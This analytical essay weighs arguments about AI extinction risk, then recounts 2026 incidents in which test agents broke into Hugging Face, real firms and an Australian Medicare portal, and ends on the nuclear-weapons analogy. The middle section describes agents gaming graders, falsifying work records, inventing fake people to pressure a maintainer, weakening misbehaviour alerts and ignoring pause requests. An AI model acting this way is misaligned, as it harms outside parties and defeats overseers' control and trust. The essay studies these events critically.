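Pinker's argument combines a claim about the meaning of intelligence with a claim about what people will build. The first offers little comfort, because a system might understand perfectly well that people don't want to be turned into paperclips and do it anyway, just as a swindler understands that his victims want to keep their money. Calling such a system stupid would not make it less dangerous. The second claim can be checked. A technologically sophisticated company unintentionally built agents that pursued an evaluation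 so single-mindedly that they broke into another company, even though it had not put them in charge of anything. Pinker can fairly say that this is a long way from turning the planet into paperclips, but he can no longer say that sophisticated people don't make systems of that general kind.

Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November, at much greater length, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opens with the worse of the two endings of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence cures most diseases, ends poverty and then, in mid-2030, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. He sets this beside Alexander's own estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three. The story is hard to take seriously, which is partly why he chose it. But its implausibility, like Xing's doubts about engineered viruses,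 counts against one route to disaster and not against a loss of control in general.

He also makes a point that isn't quite fair, that the authors' most likely year was 2027, which was then only six weeks away. In the passage he quotes, the killing happens in 2030, so 2027 can only be their date for the advances that lead up to it, and their median dates were later than 2027.

### Do the warnings do harm?

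Huang thinks the warnings are "hurtful" because they may scare young people away from college. Pinker has argued more broadly, since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, that people who believe catastrophe is coming whatever they do may stop trying to prevent it. His evidence is a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, which *A Detailed Critique of One Section* quotes. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that they should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love.

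The survey is weak support because it wasn't about AI and doesn't show that warnings made anyone gloomy. Gloomy people may just be more likely to agree with gloomy statements. The critic who quotes it adds that some writers on catastrophe have considered the psychological effects and stress how good the future could be. The people most alarmed by Coxon's recent posts called for legislation, which also counts against the claim that warnings lead to fatalism.

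The delay that Andreessen warns about is a more serious harm, since people might wait longer for cures. Persuasion's essay extends the point to catastrophes and suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity", because AI could help against asteroids, famine and climate change. The objection about lost benefits is fairly easy to answer, because a two-year delay would only postpone benefits that extinction would eliminate. For the other catastrophes, the answer depends on how large the risks are. The annual risk from asteroids, at least, is so small that a short delay would add very little danger.

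### What a motive can show

In the CBS interview, Huang said the warnings made no sense to him coming from the people giving them, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the British science writer Philip Ball describes extinction as a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else. He argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated the myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and that the idea of a machine clever enough to end the world flatters the people building it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, suspects that the warnings are a bid for authority, because the people giving them present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only ones who can make it safe.

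In a 2023 essay, Andreessen borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's distinction between the Baptists who supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was evil and the bootleggers who supported it because they profited from it. Andreessen thinks the campaign for AI regulation has both, and that the bootleggers are executives who want rules to protect them from competitors. He may be right, but their motives don't determine whether AI is dangerous, just as the bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether alcohol ruined families. Andreessen also has a financial interest in opposing regulation, because he invests in AI companies.

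A speaker's motive affects how much evidence a warning provides. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and then hears an executive warn of it. If the executive would give that warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, the warning triples the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability rises to 25%. If he would give it 90% of the time in either case, because it is good for business, the listener should stay at 10%. A motive can make a warning uninformative, but the warning is evidence against the danger only if the speaker would be less likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't.

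Huang's view should be discounted for the same reason. As Hong observes, rapid AI development helps Nvidia sell more chips, so Huang would probably have dismissed the warnings whether or not they were true. It is also hard to establish which motive is at work. Huang has suggested that some of the talk of doom is meant to win business for cybersecurity firms, but days after his interview with Klein, Nvidia launched its own product for controlling rogue agents, and more security would also sell more chips. The Breakthrough Journal notes that people read the developers' alarm either as proof that the danger is real or as a sign that the developers want relief from ruinous spending. The alarm is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show which is right.

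Resignations such as Hinton's and Coxon's are better evidence, because the people who resigned gave something up. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Coxon has since pledged to donate his equity. The pledge is better evidence of his sincerity than of his claim. Ball is right that journalists asked too little about how Coxon came to believe it, and that building a technology doesn't make someone an authority on what it will do to the world. People who already fear superintelligence are also especially likely to apply to Anthropic, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

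Ball's theory conflicts with the dates, some of which he gives himself. Companies may well have spread the idea and profited from it, but they did not invent it. Turing and Good had it before there was an industry to impose it, and Bostrom's book came out in 2014, before OpenAI existed.

Suspicion of motives is most useful when it leads somebody to look for documents. Huang made one accusation that others can check, that the companies are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". Amodei has said that agreements between rivals on pacing might be illegal without government help, so lawmakers can ask which exemptions the companies want and who would gain from them. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* offers tobacco and oil as warnings about powerful industries. Internal documents showed that tobacco companies had tried to weaken public health measures, and that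 a large oil producer's own climate projections contradicted its public statements. Those companies were playing danger down, as companies with something to sell normally do. To show that AI companies are exaggerating it, somebody would need documents in which executives privately call the risk a fiction. Coxon reports that the people building AI "earnestly believe" in the risk.

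## What do the 2026 incidents with AI agents show?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government laboratory each disclosed that AI agents they were running had attacked strangers' computers. Their reports are better evidence than interviews with executives, because organisations rarely invent failures that embarrass them. But the three organisations mostly investigated themselves, and they chose what to publish.

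### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had broken in, but the company did not know whose agent it was. It had pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own.

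OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks, to decide what safeguards the models would need. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Some of these could not be solved by the intended route, though the designers had not meant them to be impossible.

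The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and offline. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were mostly stuck, since 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

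METR concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues to how the grader worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. The agents could have passed by handing in the flags, so the attack did not raise their scores.

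Models write working notes before they act, and these notes show that the agents behaved differently from one another. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but kept reasoning towards the goal. Another stopped, then resumed when a fellow agent posted a "GO" that it had no authority to give. A few refused to take part, and one wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their work, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it checked.

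The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained passwords for the company's messaging system. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Then they gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

METR's work also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. Because there was so much text, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The totals are therefore approximate, and the finding about motive is a judgement based mostly on what the agents under investigation wrote.

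### Three breaches at Anthropic

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into a total of three real organisations. The earliest run dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

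The models were supposed to be attacking fictional companies. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, they were online. Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and carried on. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
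- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model's notes said that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself back into believing in the simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An unnamed research model, the newest, worked out that its target was real and stopped.

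Anthropic suggests that newer models may be getting better at this, but adds that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. That caveat deserves more weight, because the models faced different situations and Mythos 5, though newer than Opus 4.7, did something arguably more reckless.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent hacked a government website without being asked to. The agent was researching public spending on medicine in June when it tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but no patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer",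 while his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI's handling of the breach caused much of the anger. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament on 23 November, reports that staff found the email on the afternoon of 11 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

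Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

### What does a rate of 8% mean?

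The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. On 28 July its security staff noticed odd traffic leaving one of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that its researchers had run a hacking challenge for agents on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised.

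In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project run by volunteers. It researched the maintainers, invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it had never before seen such clear, unprompted deception of real people.

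The runs were unevenly divided between the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The 8% is therefore an average over models that behaved very differently, and a different mix of models would have changed it. The runs were also not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort. The ten bad runs are closer to a few connected events than to ten separate ones, so the usual margin of error for a sample of 122 would be misleading.

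The conditions were also far from normal use. AISI had asked the agent to hack, given it internet access and turned off the classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds. The 8% risk of behaviour such as inventing fake volunteers therefore does not apply to someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter.

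The measured rate of attacks depends heavily on what testers count and how they set up the test. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. That reduction can't really be applied to AISI's 8%, because OpenAI measured different behaviour under different conditions. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, roughly 1,900 times lower than AISI's rate, but Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, whereas AISI counted attempts.

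Even a very low rate of deception would produce many cases if people gave agents enough tasks, much as Bostrom's few would-be destroyers matter once millions of people have the means to cause destruction. But AISI has seen no clear sign of such deception outside tests. Its result shows that at least one leading model can deceive strangers without being told to, but not how often this would happen.

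### Was this loss of control?

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators says they think the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI regards its problem as mostly prosaic, which he insists it is not.

The agents' actions are strong evidence for this view. Hundreds of them acted against OpenAI's intentions for days, and some wrote in their notes that they were out of bounds. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group later. This fits the argument that most goals give a system a reason to gain resources.

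But OpenAI was able to stop the agents, which were using computers it could switch off. It began ending the runs on 19 July, the day it found the agents through a security alert. Anthropic saw no sign that its models had tried to copy themselves elsewhere or deliberately escape. The "swarm", as some of OpenAI's agents called themselves, was also badly organised, with agents getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause.

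People can shut down an AI system only if they know they need to. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using an unauthorised message board. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance, and testing resumed. Control lapsed while nobody was looking in the right place. It would be fair to call this a temporary loss of control, which is very different from the permanent loss that Christiano fears.

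### Was it bad security?

Anthropic describes its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) The other cases offer plenty of support for this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' notes but did not run it on these tests. It believes that doing so would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

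Bad security explains how the agents could reach strangers' computers, but not why they attacked them. AISI's faulty prompts don't explain the whole pattern either, because in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was working on a research question rather than a challenge. Mythos 5 went to such lengths to publish its package, even trying to raise money for a phone number, that Anthropic itself says the behaviour fell short of ideal whatever the model believed.

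This explanation is also not very reassuring, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI employ some of the most experienced people in the field and all three made serious mistakes within a few months. Companies with less expertise will presumably make more, so agents will not stay safe for long if their safety depends on nobody misconfiguring anything.

### Software without a will

The Breakthrough Journal, whose authors are long-standing critics of environmental alarm and claim no expertise in AI, accepts that the incidents were serious but sees little evidence that the agents acted "of their own volition". It argues that models learned human tactics from human writing, and that training then rewarded undetected cheating, so the models cheated more. It attributes the rest to impossible tasks, a nearly unlimited computing budget and a badly secured test environment.

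OpenAI's findings mostly support this. During one of the training runs that contributed to the main model, its agents increasingly probed for hidden files and grading code, and the training reinforced the habit. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messages came from training that taught agents to work in teams. Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this sort of thing "genie behavior". The term suits agents that deliver what someone asked for in a way that nobody wanted.

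Everyday accidents with agents look even less like rebellion. HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト* reports that researchers at Texas A&M University rebuilt reported incidents as 108 offline tests and reproduced the harm in 96 of them, though they sometimes needed older models or an adjusted set-up. In 62 tests there was no attacker, and the models fell into ordinary traps, such as a test that shared a database with the live business or a payment in the wrong units. The most common causes of damage were acting on the wrong target and having permission to do something drastic without a check or limit. Repeating a rule such as "do not change anything" in the user's instructions did not prevent most of the harm.

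The Breakthrough Journal is probably right about the cause, but its explanation is less comforting than it seems, because a habit of cheating reinforced by training could be as hard to remove as a wish. The journal also calls "misalignment" an incoherent idea, because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys a ban on hacking. People do use the word loosely, but its meaning is clear in this case, because OpenAI did not want its agents to break into Hugging Face and they did.

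The journal's most useful finding is that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, which fits AISI's caveats and the hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured. But the journal goes too far when it adds that every prominent incident came from a setting designed to test a model's limits. The Medicare agent was looking up spending figures, and in October OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work had weakened alerts meant to catch misbehaviour. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation".

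These accounts conflict less than their proponents suggest, because training can produce the behaviour and poor security can let it reach the public. Someone who accepts both can still worry about what more capable agents with the same tendencies would do.

### Warnings without much damage

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It seems to have worked as one inside the industry. The attack was one of Amodei's reasons for calling for a slowdown in September. AISI now requires its researchers to justify giving agents internet access. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had cut its frontier training off from the live internet and was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met its safety standards.

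The public had less to see, because the known damage was limited to some compromised private data and passwords and a good deal of work for security teams. Nobody died, and nothing happened that could make the danger of AI as plain to the public as Hiroshima made the danger of the bomb. At the end of September, Bill Gates still thought the world "isn't awake to the dangers of this technology", according to a post quoted in Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*

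Australia is the main exception. The Medicare breach dominated the headlines there because Australians prize and trust the scheme, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The government set up a taskforce, considered making companies report such incidents and planned an AI safety law for 2027. Yet its officials had rated the impact as low, and the attack on Hugging Face was much more severe. Australians seem to have reacted more to whose system was breached than to what the agent took. They were already wary of AI before the news broke, with 44% seeing it as a risk and 17% as an opportunity in an August survey.

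To serve as warnings, incidents also have to be disclosed in time, and these were mostly disclosed late and incompletely. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such incidents, has collected 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and that fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Some cases became public only because outsiders found them. Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later in September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents at once, along with a new process for reporting them internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

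The incidents continued, and some were more bizarre than frightening. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). People who keep hearing such stories could become more careful, or they could conclude that rogue agents are a nuisance that somebody always catches. AISI warns against the second conclusion. In several of its cases, the attack narrowly failed because a person was paying attention, not because a technical barrier stopped it.

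OpenAI and AISI had both reported that tasks which seemed impossible helped cause their own incidents. Months later, in October, Trajectory Labs, a company that researches AI risk, still ran an experiment in which it told agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly instructed them never to stop. On 20 October about 40 of the agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the real problems, for administrators' passwords and private records. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch could not confirm. Epoch set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff and received 487 messages in three hours.

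## Where does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold, and where does it fail?

At the World AI Cannes Festival in February 2024, Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, defended the open letter his organisation had published the year before. He said people had already decided to handle some technologies with special care, such as human cloning and open-source nuclear research. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, replied that a nuclear weapon is a specific application of a wider technology, while AI has many applications. LeCun, also on the panel, called the comparison "ridiculous", according to *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (Wodecki, 2024).

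Rossi identified a real difference, but it doesn't answer Brakel. Human cloning is also one application of a wider technology, and countries that ban it still allow most of genetics. Her point is a good reason to restrict particular systems or uses rather than AI as a whole. Brakel could agree with that, since the letter asked only for a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4.

Hesse's conditions for a good analogy apply here too. A shared feature can support a conclusion, and a difference can block one, only if it is relevant to that conclusion. The table applies this test to nine features that come up often in the debate.

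| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Conclusion it supports or blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | One bomb can destroy a city | Disputed, with no mass deaths so far | Blocks "AI could kill millions because the bomb could" |
| Dual use | Power stations and bombs share materials and some equipment | The same model can help a chemist or a poisoner | Supports precautions against misuse; blocks a clean split between peaceful and military systems |
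| Rivalry between states | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China, and also companies | Supports the warning that rivals will cut corners |
| Purpose | Destruction | Almost any intellectual work | Blocks a ban on the whole technology |
| Physical bottleneck | Fissile material | Chips for training, very little for copying | Supports monitoring of training; blocks recall after release |
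| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private companies | Blocks reliance on military custody; supports public oversight |
| Predictability | Designers can calculate the yield fairly well | Developers learn what a model can do by testing it | Blocks safety limits fixed by calculation in advance |
| Acting by itself | Somebody has to fire it | Agents plan and act | Blocks deterrence as a way to restrain the system itself |
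| Public demonstration | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Nothing comparable | Blocks the expectation that the public will demand controls |

### Sudden destruction or slow collapse

A language model has nothing that corresponds to the energy of nuclear fission, so the bomb's power is not evidence that AI is powerful. An argument that AI could kill millions has to rest on what AI systems can do. Nuclear history is useful to people who already accept the danger and want to know how governments have dealt with threats on that scale.

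In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) charted ten features that AI shares with nuclear weapons and ten that only AI has. One shared feature is that both "pose catastrophic risks", and one difference is that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. The evidence for catastrophic risk therefore comes from past events for the bomb, but from forecasts for AI. Although the two lists are equally long, Klyman and Piliero think the differences matter more, and they are right not to judge the comparison by counting features.

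*Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), keeps the nuclear comparison but recommends nuclear winter as the better parallel. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight, so harvests would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. On this view, AI is a disruption that spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. Disinformation makes people distrust each other, social media algorithms divide them further, and fake images and recordings weaken their shared sense of what is real. The article also warns that treating AI as an instant, total threat could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

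Nuclear winter is a better parallel than the explosions themselves for harms that build on one another without a single decisive event. It would also fit a gradual but permanent loss of control. But it is an odd parallel for harms already under way, because a nuclear winter would have an unmistakable beginning. The famine could also kill more people than the explosions, so it isn't a milder image.

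Because of nuclear winter, a country that destroyed its enemy without being hit in return might starve anyway. A government that won the race to superintelligence and then lost control of it would be in a similar position. Deterrence gives a country a reason to hold back only if somebody can retaliate, but the danger of harming itself would be a reason even if it had no rivals left.

### What the technology is for

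At Cannes, LeCun objected to the comparison mainly because the two technologies have different purposes. He said AI makes people smarter, while nuclear weapons are designed to wipe out entire cities. He wanted to judge AI by whether humanity would be better off with or without it.

A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses only a weapon, but one that gave up AI would also lose help with medicine, translation and much else, so the bomb is a poor precedent for banning AI altogether. But a technology's purpose doesn't limit how much harm it can do. In 1984, a gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. LeCun himself added that any powerful technology can do good or harm, so the purpose of AI is a weak reason for confidence.

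Rossi and LeCun both accepted rules for AI products but opposed rules for research, because they thought research would make AI safer. That distinction was easier to defend in 2024, before agents that were still in testing broke into Hugging Face. Rules that applied only to finished products would not have covered those agents.

It may be fairer to compare AI with nuclear technology as a whole, which also generates electricity. Even so, Klyman and Piliero find that peaceful uses can be clearly separated from weapons in nuclear technology but not in AI. A country can run power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep nuclear power separate from weapons. But the same AI system that helps scientists find new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

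Peaceful and military nuclear technology overlap. France extracts plutonium from used fuel to make new fuel for its power stations, so it is wrong to say that extraction has no peaceful purpose. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. India got the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The difference between peaceful and military technology is therefore one of degree, though a large one. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. Inspectors can measure that percentage, but no instrument can distinguish an AI model meant for chemists from one meant for poisoners.

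*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) concludes that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Such rules make sense for a hospital's diagnostic software or a bank's lending model, where a regulator already knows the business. They help less with a general model that isn't yet tied to a sector, or with an agent that leaves the sector it was working in.

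### Weighing plutonium and copying a file

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. That much solid plutonium metal is about the size of a large orange. An inspector can weigh it, measure its radiation and seal the container.

Inspectors can also tell whether any has gone missing, using simple bookkeeping:

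material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 100, ships 80 and has 512 at the end. It should have 520, so 8 kilograms are unaccounted for. Measurements are never exact, so a large plant will always have some discrepancy, but one of that size gives inspectors something to investigate.

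An AI model with one trillion parameters, or weights, takes up 2 terabytes if each is stored in two bytes. A network link of 10 gigabits per second can copy that file in about 27 minutes. The inspectors' bookkeeping would show nothing missing, because the original would still be there.

In practice, a thief would have a harder time, because the developer can limit how much data leaves its network. At 10 megabits per second, copying the same file would take more than 18 days, which gives security staff a reasonable chance of noticing. The thief would also need computers to run the model. If each chip had 80 gigabytes of memory, he would need 25 just to hold it. But that is a tiny fraction of what the developer needed to train the model, and he could rent them.

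The comparison gives developers a good reason to guard unreleased model weights as closely as a state guards plutonium, but it fails once the weights are out. Klyman and Piliero point out that other countries can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists moving across borders, but that very little can stop the spread of a model once its developer has released it openly.

### Counting chips instead

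Since inspectors can't weigh software, many researchers want governments to keep track of chips. Klyman and Piliero call the need for physical inputs the one fortunate similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. Just as a bomb needs fissile material, an advanced model needs large numbers of specialised chips, which few countries can make. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

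*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which rely on this idea. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments have more influence over chips than over data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects that come from a small number of suppliers. They acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that once somebody releases a trained model, controls on the hardware that trained it may no longer achieve much.

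Another difference is at least as important. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so inspectors can use much the same figure for decades, but the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model is not fixed. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it takes 100,000 chips this year and that better methods halve the number every year. After five years, 3,125 would be enough. A limit that covers every dangerous training run today would then miss most of them, unless governments kept lowering it and inspected many more data centres. Klyman and Piliero also list falling cost among the features that set AI apart.

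Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. Plutonium in an undeclared building is a violation by itself, but a warehouse full of chips might have a harmless use, such as weather forecasting. Hatz reports that Baker, who studied how countries verified nuclear arms agreements, is more hopeful. Baker thinks that checking an AI treaty might become no harder than the nuclear checks that have succeeded, if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

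Chips are a decent counterpart to fissile material for controlling the next very large training run, but a poor one for controlling a model that already exists.

### Two scorpions or two drivers

The comparison is strongest on rivalry, because how governments and companies behave when they distrust each other doesn't depend on the technology. In 1953 Oppenheimer likened the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other but only at the risk of its own life. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth applies the image to the United States and China, and to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

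Game theorists, who study decisions that depend on what others decide, have two standard models for such a rivalry. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each has a reason to betray the other although both would do better by staying silent. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Applied to AI, the two models rank the possible outcomes for one side as follows, where 4 is the best and 1 the worst:

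| What happens | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| We race and the rival slows down | 4 | 4 |
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| We slow down and the rival races | 1 | 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In Chicken, it should slow down if it is sure that its rival won't. The only difference between the models is whether losing the race is worse than what happens if neither side slows down. Officials who think that falling behind China would be the worst outcome are implicitly treating the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Those who expect an uncontrolled race to end in extinction are treating it as something closer to Chicken.

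Kluth thinks the game of Chicken fits AI better than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Rivals who play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly can learn to cooperate, which is how he explains the stability of the Cold War, but AI is changing too fast for that. He borrows the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies with matches in a room full of petrol. Either might start a fire by accident, even though neither would light a match on purpose.

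Chicken is also an imperfect comparison, because both drivers survive if one swerves. If one AI developer slows down but its rival builds a system that nobody can control, the first developer is as badly off as if it had raced. Only a restraint that applies to both would help, so the case for an agreement is stronger than in either game, and the case for slowing down alone is weaker.

Most scholars in Hatz's review reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is not a weapon, but some still find the comparison with nuclear rivalry useful. Stafford and colleagues built a model that combines nuclear rivalry with features of patent races. They found that the race was especially dangerous when competitors were closely matched, and that investment in safety could increase the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

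The Cold War also offers a precedent for rivals helping to make each other safer. Klyman and Piliero describe how the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Klyman and Piliero want the United States and China to share AI safety technology in a similar way. As a caution, Hatz cites Ding's finding that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology took close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. AI developers also do not yet have any safety technology that works as reliably as a lock.

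### Who decides, and who stands guard

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for War on the Rocks, compares this power with that of the people who run the leading AI companies. An executive who releases a model doesn't kill anyone directly, but other people may use the model to harm millions. She recounts that one of Altman's former colleagues told another that Altman wasn't the person "who should have his finger on the button".

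Gibbons thinks the comparison fails because AI executives face fewer restraints than the president, who controls the US nuclear arsenal. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, the 25th Amendment allows for his removal if he can't do the job, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. AI executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. She concludes that AI companies need outside oversight, with rules that apply to all of them.

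She acknowledges doubts about how the restraints on a president work in practice, but those restraints are weaker than her contrast requires. A president under attack might have only minutes to decide, and impeachment takes at least weeks, so only a refusal by officers could stop a launch in time. A company usually prepares a release for weeks, and it can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Her conclusion is therefore more practical than the comparison suggests, because outsiders have a better chance of stopping a reckless release than a reckless launch, provided the law gives somebody the power to do it.

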